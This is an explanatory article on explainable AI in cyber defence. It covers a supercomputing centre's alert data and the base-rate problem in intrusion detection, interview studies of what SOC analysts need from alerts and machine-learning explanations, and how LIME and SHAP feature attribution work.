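# Explainable AI for cyber defence: what intrusion detection and log-analysis systems must show the analysts who act on them

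## How a security operations centre finds attacks, and why its alarms are hard to judge

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that monitor an organisation's computers and networks for attacks and respond to them. The tools process far more data than people could read: records of network connections, program files, and logs of who signed in and what ran. When something in the data resembles an attack, a tool raises an alert, and a person decides whether it is real and what to do about it. People used to write the criteria for alerts by hand. Many tools now use machine learning instead, or as well, which means that a program derives the criteria from data. The result can be a formula with millions of terms that nobody can read.

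Explainable AI is a set of methods for making the outputs of AI programs understandable. In cyber defence, the reader of an explanation is typically an analyst who has a few minutes for each item in a long queue and the authority to disconnect a server or close the case.

### One alert, from log to report

One night in November 2021, an attacker took over a server at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research centre at the University of Illinois with more than 17,000 active users. Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed the attack from the centre's records in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, a 2024 USENIX Security paper.

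The log source was Zeek, a widely used open-source program that records network connections and raises an alert when traffic matches a rule. At 03:42 the attacker reached PostgreSQL, a database program on the server, through a user account that had no password. Two minutes later the attacker downloaded three files. Neither act raised an alert. The first alert came when the server, now under the attacker's control, contacted 250 outside machines within five seconds to find the ones that would answer, a technique called scanning.

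The alert went to the centre's SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects logs and alerts from many sources, correlates them and displays them to analysts. No one acted on it for almost three and a half hours, while the attacker used the server to guess passwords elsewhere. The number of alerts rose to 1,101; the average machine on that network produces 0.14 in four hours. At 07:11 an analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off. The team opened a ticket, the case file in which staff record evidence and actions, and about an hour later outside vendors confirmed that one of the downloaded files was malicious. By evening the SOC had blocked outside access to PostgreSQL on certain servers. Forensic study could not begin until a snapshot of the machine was ready on 23 December.

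The last step is a closing report on how the attacker got in, when, and with what result. Analysts cannot always establish these facts, even in hindsight. Of 227 such reports that NCSA's staff wrote on successful attacks between 2002 and 2022, 78% identify the method of entry and only 54% identify when the attack began.

Many SOCs divide this work by seniority. Tier 1 analysts, who are usually junior, do the triage, giving each alert a first check and then closing it or passing it on. Tier 2 investigates the alerts passed on, and tier 3 takes the hardest cases. In *Alert Alchemy*, Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 people who write or manage network detection rules. One described a first line that reduces 300 alerts to five for the senior staff. In such a SOC, the least experienced people make nearly all the final decisions, because nobody more senior routinely sees the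 alerts they close.

### Rules, classifiers and anomaly detectors

Every alert in the NCSA case came from a written rule. A signature is a rule that describes a known kind of attack. In common network tools such as Snort and Suricata, it lists conditions on the addresses, the protocol and the content of the traffic, and can include a message to the analyst and notes on the threat. Its author has to choose how narrow to make it, because a narrow rule misses variants of the same attack and a broad one also matches innocent traffic. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of which rule designs waste analysts' time, found that rules significantly increase workload when they match a generalised characteristic, which authors choose for coverage, or when they fail to distinguish successful attacks from unsuccessful ones.

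A supervised classifier learns from examples instead of a written description. Developers collect items that people have labelled as attacks or as harmless, and a training procedure adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The trained model then scores each new item. An anomaly detector needs no labelled attacks. It builds a statistical model of ordinary activity and raises an alert when something departs from that model by more than a set amount.

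The table gives an invented example of each detector on each kind of data.

| | Network traffic | Program files | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature rule | A web request contains the exact text of a known exploit | A file contains a byte sequence from a known virus | An entry records that someone erased the security log |
| Supervised classifier | A connection's timing and size resemble labelled cases of password guessing | The system functions a file calls resemble those in labelled malware | A sign-in resembles labelled cases of account theft |
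| Anomaly detector | A printer that normally exchanges a few kilobytes with the office sends two gigabytes abroad | A program's structure resembles nothing else on the company's computers | A service whose entries always follow one order produces them in another |

Unlike a signature, an anomaly detector can in principle catch an attack that nobody has described before. But unusual activity is often innocent, especially at a place like NCSA, where legitimate researchers connect from all over the world.

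Machine learning supplements detection rules but has not replaced them. None of the people Vermeer and colleagues interviewed between 2020 and 2022 named it as an important replacement for rules, and one company that was investing in it still sold most of its clients the signature service. Use has since spread quickly. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of 444 practitioners surveyed for the SANS Institute, a security training company, said they used AI or machine-learning tools. Of all respondents, only 36% had made the tools part of a defined workflow, while 43% used them with no agreed way of checking the output.

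### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a SOC's tools examine 1,000,000 events a day and 20 of those events are malicious. The detector is very good. It flags 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. That makes 0.99 × 20, or about 20, true alerts, and 0.001 × 999,980, or about 1,000, false ones. The chance that a given alert is real is then:

P(attack | alert) = 19.8 / (19.8 + 1,000) ≈ 1.9%

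The cause is the base rate, the share of all events that are attacks. Here it is 1 in 50,000, so even a tiny error rate on harmless events produces far more false alarms than there are attacks. People tend to neglect the base rate and take "99% detection" to mean "99% of alerts are real", a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to attack detection and argued that, on reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in a detector's performance. In the example, even a 100% detection rate would leave the share of alerts that are real below 2%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise that share to about 17%. For an alert to be as likely real as false, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to roughly 0.002%,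 or one mistake in 50,000 harmless events. Axelsson warned in the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, that the necessary rate may be unattainable in some cases.

A high proportion of correct verdicts is therefore poor evidence that an analyst triages alerts well. An analyst who closed every alert in the example unread would be right 98% of the time but would miss every attack.

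The same arithmetic gives a way to judge explanations. The odds that an alert in the example is real start at about 1 to 50. To bring them to even, the analyst needs evidence that is about 50 times as common among real alerts as among false ones. An explanation that looks equally persuasive for real and false alerts does not change the odds, however clear it is.

### What the alerts at NCSA turned out to be

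Axelsson's argument uses assumed numbers, but Yang and colleagues had data on 115 million Zeek alerts from 2018 to 2022, which they could compare with the reports on attacks that had succeeded. Alerts averaged about 134,000 a day until August 2020 and about 25,000 a day from December 2020. The researchers worked out, as far as they could, why each of the 14.4 million alerts in the later period had fired.

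| Cause | Meaning | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True attack | The attacker got in or did damage | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt | The attacker tried and failed | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | The rule matched correctly, but the activity was legitimate | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | Nobody could establish the cause | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

Nearly all of that 0.01% comes from the PostgreSQL break-in, which produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. The other two successful attacks in the period produced 13 between them, fewer than one in every million alerts.

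The largest group, benign triggers, does not fit the division into true and false alarms. When a company that NCSA has hired to test its defences scans the network, the scanning alert is correct but of no interest to anyone who knows about the contract. Some studies count such alerts as false positives and others do not, which matters because the remedies differ. A false positive in the strict sense calls for a better rule or model. With a benign trigger, the detector has worked as intended, but the analyst lacks context, the facts outside the alert that settle its meaning.

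Hired testers caused 2.7 million of the alerts at NCSA. Another 1.4 million came from websites that had outside domain names but ran on the centre's own addresses. This pattern can indicate a hijacked machine, but at NCSA it usually indicated a joint research project. The 49% includes about 2.7 million purely informational alerts, most of them notices that logging had failed, and without these the share drops to about 30%. But the researchers counted only cases with clear evidence, so some of the unknown alerts are probably benign triggers too.

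Even this took two SOC analysts a good deal of manual work. They went through the alerts category by category, listed approved scanners and old systems, and asked users and administrators what particular machines were for. Much of this context had never been written down. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, turned out to be an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the centre's blocking system.

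That blocking system, the Black Hole Router, cuts off addresses whose behaviour matches high-confidence patterns, and it handled 45% of the alerts automatically. That left about 13,800 alerts a day for a SOC with nine members. If all nine had worked only on alerts for eight hours a day, every day of the year, each alert would have received about 19 seconds of one analyst's time.

Zeek detected only seven of the eleven attacks that succeeded during the four years of alert data. Account holders noticed two of the others, and other tools or parties, such as a mailing list for network administrators, revealed the last two. The alerts mostly responded to what attackers did after they got in, mainly scanning and guessing passwords. An intruder who signed in with a stolen password and quietly copied some meeting notes triggered no alert. Analysts could also easily miss a relevant alert among all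 the others. When someone with an internal account ran cryptocurrency-mining software on the centre's machines, the single relevant alert was one of 24,921 that day.

The researchers found one promising signal, which was how rare a machine's combination of alerts was on a given day. All three attacks for which they had the data stood out on this measure. Three cases are too few to show that the method works, but they suggest that an analyst would benefit from seeing how unusual an alert is for the machine in question.

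These findings come only from network alerts at one SOC, on an unusually open research network. A company behind a strict firewall would see different proportions, as would a team that relied on endpoint detection and response (EDR), the software on individual computers that records activity, raises alerts and can block programs.

Anyone who trains a classifier to detect attacks must also decide how to label failed attacks, which can number in the millions. Labelling them harmless teaches the model to ignore patterns that attackers use, while labelling them malicious makes it produce even more alerts that need no action. Public benchmark datasets mostly avoid this problem because they use attacks simulated on a controlled network and label all other traffic benign. A detector can therefore do very well on a benchmark without much changing an NCSA analyst's queue of alerts.

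### Why oversight gets harder

SOCs keep adding sources of data. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that 42% of them put all incoming data into the SIEM, often with no plan for retrieving it. Each source has gaps, and reducing the volume creates more. At NCSA, Zeek reports a scan of 200 machines as a single alert and leaves out the list of machines. Yang and colleagues could identify the target from only about half of the alerts they studied. For the rest, they had to search the connection logs, which NCSA deletes after two years because of their size.

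The rules accumulate as well. A commercial set can contain tens of thousands, and Vermeer and colleagues found that SOCs that buy such sets can switch rules off but gain little from editing them, since the next update undoes the changes. Old rules stay in place because checking them one by one takes more work than leaving them, and because nobody wants to remove a rule that would later have caught an attack. When the researchers asked what should improve, the most common answer, from 6 of the 17, was better documentation, including a history of past changes. Staff turnover makes the lack of documentation a bigger problem. In the 2025 SANS survey, the most common length of service in a SOC was three to five years, so a rule can easily remain in use long after the person who knew why it was written has left.

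Detectors also change while they are in use. One SOC in the interviews synchronised its systems with a vendor's new rule, which treated any use of SMB1, an old file-sharing protocol, as malicious. Many companies still used SMB1 for ordinary work, and one participant said the resulting flood of alerts "broke everything". But a person could find the new rule, read its one condition and disable it. A vendor that retrains a classifier without notice can cause the same kind of shift, with no single rule for analysts to find. The same file may score as harmless one day and as malware the next, and what analysts had learned about which alerts to trust goes out of date without their knowing it.

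Analysts are also short of time. Estimates of their workload vary widely, and most come from companies that sell products meant to reduce it. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reported a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs. The median organisation received about 100 alerts a day, but a few very large ones raised the mean to nearly 1,000. According to CIO Dive, a 2026 Ponemon Institute survey of 649 practitioners for Crogl, another such vendor, found an average of 4,330 alerts a day, of which organisations investigated 37%. Vectra AI, which sells detection tools, surveyed 1,450 security professionals and reported 2,992 alerts a day for 2025, down from 3,832 the year before, according to Techzine.

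The figures differ partly because they include both medians and means, and probably also because respondents do not all count the same things as alerts. Even the lowest figure is enough to cause trouble. The median time for a thorough investigation in the Prophet survey was about 45 minutes, so investigating a hundred alerts a day would take 75 hours, or more than nine people working eight-hour shifts. In the 2025 SANS survey, whose sponsor Elastic also sells security software, the most common size of a fully staffed SOC was between two and ten people, usually covering the whole day and night.

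Teams therefore leave some alerts uninvestigated, 28% on average in the Prophet survey. Sixty percent of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved to matter. Forty percent had switched off a detection rule, or said they might, because they lacked the people to follow up its alerts. Prophet has a commercial interest in publicising such numbers, but NCSA's figure of 19 seconds per alert, which was not used to sell anything, also suggests that analysts cannot investigate every alert.

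An AI tool that investigates alerts is an obvious response to the shortage, but overseeing it is a further problem. In the 2026 survey, Crowley describes the risk as "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge".

### What an explanation can explain

Researchers distinguish between local and global explanations of a model. A local explanation accounts for a single output, such as the alert on one connection. A global explanation describes which properties of a connection raise or lower the model's score in general, and by how much. Analysts triaging alerts mainly need local explanations. An engineer deciding whether to deploy a model, or checking whether retraining damaged it, needs a global one.

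The other division concerns where the explanation comes from. People can read some detectors directly, such as a signature or a short decision tree, which sorts items by a chain of yes-or-no questions. They cannot read a large neural network this way, so a separate method has to produce an account of the output afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation. One family of such methods, feature attribution, gives each input a score for its share in the result. A post-hoc explanation may not match what the model actually computed, and how closely it does is called its fidelity. A rule does not have this problem, because the machine executes the same text that a person reads. Although an analyst can read any one rule in a set of 30,000, nobody can take in the whole set, so in practice people can inspect it locally but not globally.

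All of these explanations address why the detector raised an alert, but an analyst at triage also has to work out what happened on the network. The NCSA cases show that the two can be very different. For example, one scanner was active on 573 days, and it set off alerts because a single address kept probing many machines, a pattern that matches a rule. The probing came from a colleague who was testing the blocking system. Studying the rule would not have revealed this, and the researchers learned it only by investigating the address.

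The PostgreSQL break-in shows the same gap. The server's contact with 250 machines in five seconds fully explains the first alert, but the staff had to use other records to find the account without a password and the three downloaded files. They needed those facts to decide which servers to close off.

The two questions also need different checks. Checking an answer about the detector means comparing it with the detector's computation, while checking an answer about the network means consulting the logs, the register of machines and the people who run them. A post-hoc explanation can therefore have perfect fidelity to the detector even when the alert is a false alarm. A classifier may also flag a real attack for a poor reason, such as that the connection came from a range of addresses that happened to be common among the attacks in its training data. An analyst who confirms that attack from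 the logs is right about the network but still has no reason to trust the classifier's next alert.

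## What analysts say they need from alarms and from machine learning

Several research groups have asked SOC staff what is wrong with their alarms and what would help them judge one. Most of the answers come from interview studies of about 20 people each, so they are better evidence of which problems exist than of how common each one is.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners online and interviewed 21 in seven SOCs. Five were in Britain, one in Bulgaria and one in India. Two protected their own organisation, and the other five sold monitoring to customers. The researchers recruited through senior staff at organisations they had links with, so the sample is not random.

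### Where the "99%" comes from

In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools often raise false positives, and two disagreed. The figure in the paper's title comes from an interview with a lead analyst at a British provider, who said that 99% of the alarms there were false positives, "but we still have to look at them". This was one person's impression of one SOC. Survey respondents who gave estimates differed widely. One reported finding one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another reported 50 in every 200.

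Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the 99% were benign triggers rather than mistakes by the tools. They based this on what other participants told them, chiefly an incident responder at the Bulgarian SOC, and did not sort the lead analyst's alarms by cause. At NCSA, where researchers did sort the alerts, benign triggers made up about half. Benign triggers are a plausible explanation, but the interviews cannot establish what proportion of the alarms they account for.

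Analysts need to know a lot about a business and its recent changes that no alarm contains. One customer sold furniture, and every sale of a "drop table" set off an alarm for SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a website. "Drop table" is also the command for deleting a table of data. The security operations centre (SOC) could not just switch the rule off. Another team spent time investigating heavy outgoing traffic to an unfamiliar company before learning that the customer had just bought it. A third team saw a flood of unusual network messages from a new security tool that nobody had mentioned to the SOC.

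### Unreadable alarms without machine learning

The interviewees also complained about black boxes, by which they meant ordinary commercial intrusion detection systems. Only two of the 20 survey respondents used machine-learning tools. The incident responder in Bulgaria described alarms that arrive with a one-sentence description while the vendor keeps the logic behind them secret, and said that analysts stop respecting a tool when they can't see why it raised an alarm. They then have to inspect the raw traffic, which is impossible if it is encrypted. Analysts respected the correlation rules they had written themselves far more, because these combine signals from several sources and fit the network they know.

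From these complaints Alahmadi and colleagues derived five properties of a good alarm, with the acronym REACT:

- Reliable: the detector uses signs that last, unlike domain names that attackers change every week, and its makers count false alarms separately from benign triggers.
- Explainable: it gives reasons that someone without training in AI can use to decide when to trust it.
- Analytical: it supports the questions analysts ask during an investigation, such as whether the activity is still going on.
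- Contextual: it brings in facts about the network and the business, such as working hours.
- Transferable: each organisation can adapt it to its own systems.

The researchers presented the list as advice for makers of machine-learning tools, but most of the evidence behind it concerns signatures and SIEMs. Few of the participants had tried a machine-learning tool.

For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023), Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners about machine learning between November 2021 and September 2022. Of the 18, 14 had used or designed machine-learning tools for classifying security events. Only two were security analysts by job title. Seven were managers, and the rest were engineers, researchers, developers and a penetration tester, someone who breaks into systems with the owner's permission.

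Most of the analysts usually found rules easier to understand than models, but a complicated rule is clear only to its author. A manager said that when a complicated signature raises a puzzling alert, the staff look for whoever wrote it. A researcher tested new rules and new models in much the same way, by running them on old data and counting the mistakes, because reading a rule did not show what else it would match.

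In their interviews, Mink and colleagues also found that false positives put people off a tool more than opacity did, which challenges the common academic view that opacity is what keeps machine learning out of SOCs. One manager said that customers who find the false alarms annoying will "immediately throw it out". Participants did not react the same way to missed attacks, because they assumed that every tool misses some and ran several side by side.

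The ranking is less certain than it sounds, because ten participants named effectiveness, which includes false positives, as a factor in choosing a tool, and ten named usability, which includes understanding the output. One developer said that statistical tools are less common on the market because people cannot explain them. False alarms and unclear output also make each other worse, since a false alarm takes more work to handle when nobody can see why it fired.

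### Reactions to four sample explanations

Mink and colleagues then described four kinds of explanation and asked participants whether each would help. The table shows their example of each kind, for a suspicious file, and how many of the 18 participants gave each response.

| Explanation | Example | Thought it would help | Would use it to check the model | Would use it to understand the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
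| Highlighted features | The file contacts servers that attackers are known to control | 15 | 7 | 5, counted together with history |
| Object's history | Earlier attacks in which tools flagged the same file | 16 | 2 | 5, counted together with features |
| Similar examples | The file resembles three known pieces of malware | 16 | 3 | 5 |
| Confidence | The model is 90% confident | 14 | 6 | 0 |

Almost all participants liked almost all of the four, so their approval is little help in judging which are more useful. The last two columns are more informative. Participants wanted to check whether the model was working properly, understand the attack, and decide what to do. Most research on explanation deals with checking the model. A confidence score helps only with that, and no participant mentioned it as a way to understand an event. One manager compared the output of machine learning to a car's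 "check engine" light, which shows that something is wrong and leaves the rest to a mechanic.

Similar examples serve both purposes. An engineer said that if the model flags a data packet nearly identical to one it passed two weeks ago, the analyst should investigate both, because the model may have changed or the earlier packet may have been an attack that got through. But the examples have to be relevant. A developer reported that the closest matches from around the world confused people, and that matches from their own environment worked better. A manager wanted to see recent cases first, because attackers tend to repeat themselves within a campaign.

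Participants disagreed about confidence scores. One manager would have set a policy of manually investigating anything below 70%. A researcher said that a verdict with 72% confidence makes security people nervous, because they want to be either right or wrong. The manager's policy also does not account for the base rate of attacks. A model trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless files can assign 90% confidence to alerts that are mostly false.

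Several participants also wanted help with the response, such as a list of addresses and ports to block. The manager who asked for this also thought it risky, because a wrong instruction can do more damage than a wrong explanation. Another manager saw little need for it because that SOC already had playbooks, which are approved lists of steps for each kind of incident, and a tool's advice might contradict them. An engineer suggested showing how 50 experienced colleagues had prioritised similar alerts, and would have followed their lead. This would save time but repeat any mistake they shared.

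### How much detail, and for whom

In *Survey Perspective*, Rastogi, Dhanuka and colleagues (2025) studied how much explanation analysts can use. They collected 248 survey responses and interviewed 24 people: nine from tier 1, eleven from tier 2 and four from tier 3. Survey respondents saw pictures of two invented dashboards, and some interviewees judged explanations that a language model had written for realistic alerts.

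The survey data need caution. The first version of the paper, from February 2025, reports 236 responses and discloses that some submissions were AI-generated. Three graduate researchers read the responses and kept those they judged to be written by humans, but this is hard to judge reliably. The interviews, which appear in the later version, are stronger evidence.

The interviewees wanted a short summary, the evidence that pointed to an attack, and next steps. "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations," one said. They rarely mentioned using detailed charts of feature scores on a live alert. They also wanted to know the context, such as whether the user had ever opened that resource at that hour, and how separate alerts fitted together into one attack.

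Rastogi and colleagues therefore propose a framework, CORTEX, that varies the explanation with the analyst's tier, the severity of the alert and the stage of the work. Their example is a phishing email to a finance department. A tier 1 analyst sees a threat score of 91 out of 100, one line stating that the sender's domain is known to be malicious, and an instruction to isolate the device. A tier 2 analyst also sees that the device belongs to the head of the finance team, along with a timeline in which the email arrives at 08:32, someone opens it at 08:34 and a hidden program runs at 08:35. A tier 3 analyst gets the feature scores and details of the model and its training data. The display is brief during triage and more detailed when someone is writing a report or reconstructing an attack. Each explanation includes a record of which model produced it and when, for later audits.

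The idea fits what the interviewees described, though only four of them were from tier 3. Evidence from testing is limited. In a pilot, average triage time fell from 4.1 minutes with basic explanations to 3.3 with CORTEX, and mental workload fell by 18%. The researchers do not report how many analysts took part or what share of their verdicts were correct. They also report that analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, up from 64%, but this is desirable only if the model's confidence is justified.

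By default, CORTEX shows the least detail to tier 1 analysts, whose decision to close an alert is usually final. If the one-line summary is wrong, the log entries that would expose the mistake are in a view that opens fully once the case reaches tier 2, and an analyst reassured by the summary will not escalate it. A short view is reasonable at triage, but it needs to include at least one piece of raw evidence that could contradict the verdict.

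### Accepting a less accurate tool for its reasons

Rastogi and colleagues claim in their abstract that participants would accept less accurate outputs if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. The main support in the text is a remark by one analyst, who reckoned that extra information that is 60% accurate would still save time about 60% of the time, and that analysts would learn from experience when to rely on it.

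This makes some sense, because an analyst who can see the evidence can quickly discard a bad verdict. A somewhat less accurate tool that shows its evidence may therefore lead to better decisions than a more accurate one that does not. Participants in the study by Mink and colleagues made similar points about comparing a model's reasons with their own knowledge.

But the argument holds only if analysts can tell the good 60% from the bad 40%, and they may not learn to do that from experience. If an analyst dismisses a real attack because of a convincing explanation, the mistake may stay hidden for months or for good, and meanwhile the tool seems to have saved time. The word "seemed" also matters, because evidence that looks relevant can persuade people whether or not it is correct.

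Rastogi and colleagues illustrate a good explanation with three log entries in which someone fails to log in, becomes the administrator and connects to an outside address. Their explanation presents these events as a clear story and links it to an entry in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. But that entry is for the Windows command shell, and the logs come from sshd and su, which are programs for Unix-like systems such as Linux. The story also ends in "potential data exfiltration", the theft of data, though the log shows only that a connection took place. A reader can catch both problems if the log entries are shown alongside the story, but otherwise has no reason to doubt it.

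Experiments outside security point to the same danger. In a study of more than 1,500 people by Bansal and colleagues, summarised in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answers even when those answers were wrong. People and AI together still did better than the AI alone. An engineer told Mink and colleagues of the fear that a wrong explanation would convince someone that an alert was a false positive, "and then something happened as a result".

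### Disagreements between the studies

The sharpest disagreement is over false positives. For *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed eight analysts and ten managers, and 15 of the 18 said that false positives were not a major issue. The paper states that no interviewee considered them a major issue, but its table shows that one analyst and two managers raised a high false-positive rate as a problem.

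The mix of participants may partly explain this. Thirteen of the 18 worked in SOCs that defended their own organisation, where staff can adjust a detector as soon as it misfires, and all 18 said they tuned out false positives by hand. Alahmadi and colleagues list five interviewees who found intrusion-detection alarms mostly false, and all five worked for outside providers. Providers know less about the networks they watch, and some of their analysts forward every doubtful alarm for fear of looking incompetent or incurring a fine. But an in-house analyst in India also called false positives the tedious part of the job.

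Both groups of researchers may also have found that analysts lack context, but given the resulting problem different names. The most common complaint to Kokulu and colleagues, from 71% of analysts and 60% of managers, was poor visibility, meaning that they had no complete picture of the devices on the network or how these were connected. Participants said this was a cause of false positives. An analyst who cannot tell a scanner from an intruder, because nobody keeps a list of scanners, could reasonably complain about either poor visibility or false positives.

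Tolerance for false alarms also depends on whether a person checks the alarm or a system acts on it automatically. One analyst in the 2019 study, asked why people should not fully trust automation, answered "because of false positives". A false alarm wastes a few minutes if a person checks it, but it can stop a business from working if it triggers an automatic block.

The studies also conflict on what to display. Respondents to the survey by Rastogi and colleagues preferred charts to long text and put confidence scores and feature contributions among the most valuable explanations. In the interviews, people said they seldom looked at such things first, and one described the graphics as merely "OK". The interviews are the better guide for a triage screen because the interviewees had a live alert in mind, while the survey respondents judged a picture of a dashboard at leisure.

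Managers and analysts also disagree about their SOCs. In the study by Kokulu and colleagues, 78% of managers but 33% of analysts thought that their SOC had too little automation. One analyst called the SOC's reports ambiguous, while the analyst's manager thought the reporting was in perfect condition. Such disagreement affects how far to trust the findings of Mink and colleagues on analysts' needs, since managers outnumbered analysts by seven to two in their sample.

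### What people cannot report about themselves

Interviews and surveys record only what analysts notice and are willing to tell. Analysts cannot describe the attacks they dismissed by mistake and never heard of again, though a better explanation would have mattered most in those cases. Kokulu and colleagues also warn that some participants may not have answered truthfully because the subject is sensitive, and in some cases a manager chose which analyst took part.

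It takes an experiment with known right answers to show whether an explanation improves analysts' decisions, because analysts may like an explanation that does not help them. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) attempts this by comparing written reasons, displays of confidence and counterfactuals, which state what would have had to be different for the output to change. In its controlled study of security practitioners, the style of explanation significantly affected decision accuracy, trust and mental workload.

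The older interviews also describe different tools from those analysts use now. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of language models in SOCs at 17 organisations, notes that earlier research on SOC tools predates such models and concentrates on detection. Few of the people Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed used machine learning, whereas SANS (2026) found that most SOCs now use AI tools. Many analysts who once received only a score now receive fluent paragraphs, so persuasive mistakes are a more pressing risk than they were when most of these interviews took place.

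Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020) watched analysts work as well as asking them questions. For *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, they tested two tools with six analysts from US Navy SOCs. They used the National Cyber Range in Florida, an isolated test network, with about 1,000 addresses and simulated users who sent email and browsed the web. For each tool, the researchers carried out a 75-minute attack in which they planted malware on one machine, stole an administrator's credentials, moved to a second machine and copied out data. The analysts tried to follow the attack through the tool and said aloud what they were doing and why, while a researcher sat with each of them and took notes. A questionnaire and a group discussion followed.

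One tool was a commercial detector, whose vendor the researchers could not name, that scored files from network traffic on a scale of 1 to 10. The other was Situ, a government tool that scores how unusual network activity is. On a standard usability questionnaire, where 68 out of 100 is about average, Situ scored 65 and the commercial tool 57. Six people are too few for a firm comparison, and three of the researchers had also co-written an earlier paper presenting Situ. Oesch and colleagues say they were looking for usability problems, not trying to decide which tool was better.

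Some analysts misunderstood how the tools produced their scores, and distrusted or misused the tools as a result. Observation revealed this, but interviews could easily have missed it, because people who misread a score do not know that they are doing so. One analyst thought the commercial tool seemed accurate but wanted to know "why it thinks it's malicious". Situ's scores were explained in documentation on a website, but some analysts found the explanation hard to understand, and most were unsure how to use the scores. A high score meant that the traffic was unusual. An analyst who took it for the probability of an attack would investigate harmless anomalies and overlook an intruder who behaved like everyone else.

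## Feature scores for network alerts at a university

Feature attribution is a popular way to explain opaque scores like Situ's, by showing the analyst how much each input contributed. *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) compared four such methods on real alerts from the SOC of Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) in Estonia.

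### The alerts and the classifier

TalTech's SOC uses Suricata, which raises alerts based on written rules. The data cover 60 days between January and March 2022 and involve 4,401 of the university's machines and 45,339 others. A clustering program groups similar alerts and marks each group as typical or an outlier. People then labelled the groups "important" or "irrelevant". The irrelevant groups include false positives, such as alerts raised when security software looks up the address of a known criminal server, and real but low-priority threats, such as constant scanning for old vulnerabilities. Kalakoti and colleagues note in the conference version of the paper that the labelled data are public.

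The classifier therefore sorts alerts that rules have already raised, rather than searching traffic for attacks. An explanation of its output shows why one alert ranks above another.

About 40 numbers describe each group, including the rule's ID number, how often the rule fires per day, the ports, the outlier mark, and many similarity values that record how often other groups in the same cluster shared a given attribute. Before training, the researchers removed the rule's text, the time and the addresses, which keeps the classifier from memorising particular machines. But as a result, no explanation can include what the rule detects or which machine is involved, which analysts usually want to know first.

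The classifier is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network designed for sequences. The researchers took 10,000 groups of each label, trained the classifier on 80% of them and tested it on the remaining 4,000. It correctly identified 2,005 important groups and 1,980 irrelevant ones, wrongly labelled 14 irrelevant groups as important and missed one important group.

That is an accuracy of 99.6%, but half the groups in the test were important, whereas only a small fraction are in a SOC's real queue. If one group in 1,000 were important and the error rates stayed the same, only about one in eight of the groups that the classifier promoted would be important.

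### How LIME and SHAP score features

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) studies how a model behaves in the neighbourhood of one alert. It needs no access to the model's inner workings. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the alert with some of the feature values changed.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
3. Weight the copies so that those closest to the original count most.
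4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the features, that reproduces the recorded outputs as well as possible. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The coefficients describe the simple model, so they explain the real one only as well as the simple model fits it. They can also be unstable, so two almost identical alerts may get noticeably different explanations.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the de facto standard, according to Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025), in *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*. It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are features and the payout is the model's output. Let v(S) be the output when the features in a set S keep their actual values and all the others take values from a reference set of records. The Shapley value of feature i is then:

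φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all features, |F| is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. The bracket on the right is the change in output from adding feature i to S. The fraction on the left is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. So a feature's Shapley value is the average change in output from adding it, across all orders in which the features can be added.

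A hypothetical detector scores sign-ins from 0 to 1 using two features: a run of failed logins (L) and a country that is new for the account (C). Its outputs are v(none) = 0.05, v(L) = 0.25, v(C) = 0.15 and v(both) = 0.85.

| Order | Change when L joins | Change when C joins |
|---|---|---|
| L, then C | 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20 | 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60 |
| C, then L | 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 | 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 |
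| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The two values, 0.45 and 0.35, add up to 0.80, the rise from 0.05 to 0.85. Failed logins alone raise the score by only 0.20, and a new country alone by only 0.10. The other 0.50 appears only when both are present, and the formula splits it equally between them. An analyst who sees only the two values would probably take them for two separate warning signs and miss the effect of the combination.

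If the detector instead had v(L) = 0.50 and v(C) = 0.40, with the other two outputs unchanged, the combination would add nothing beyond the two features' separate effects, yet the Shapley values would still be 0.45 and 0.35. Suppose the analyst learns that the account holder is on a business trip, which explains the new country. Without C, the score drops to 0.25 in the original detector but only to 0.50 in the altered one, although the analyst would have seen the same explanation for both.

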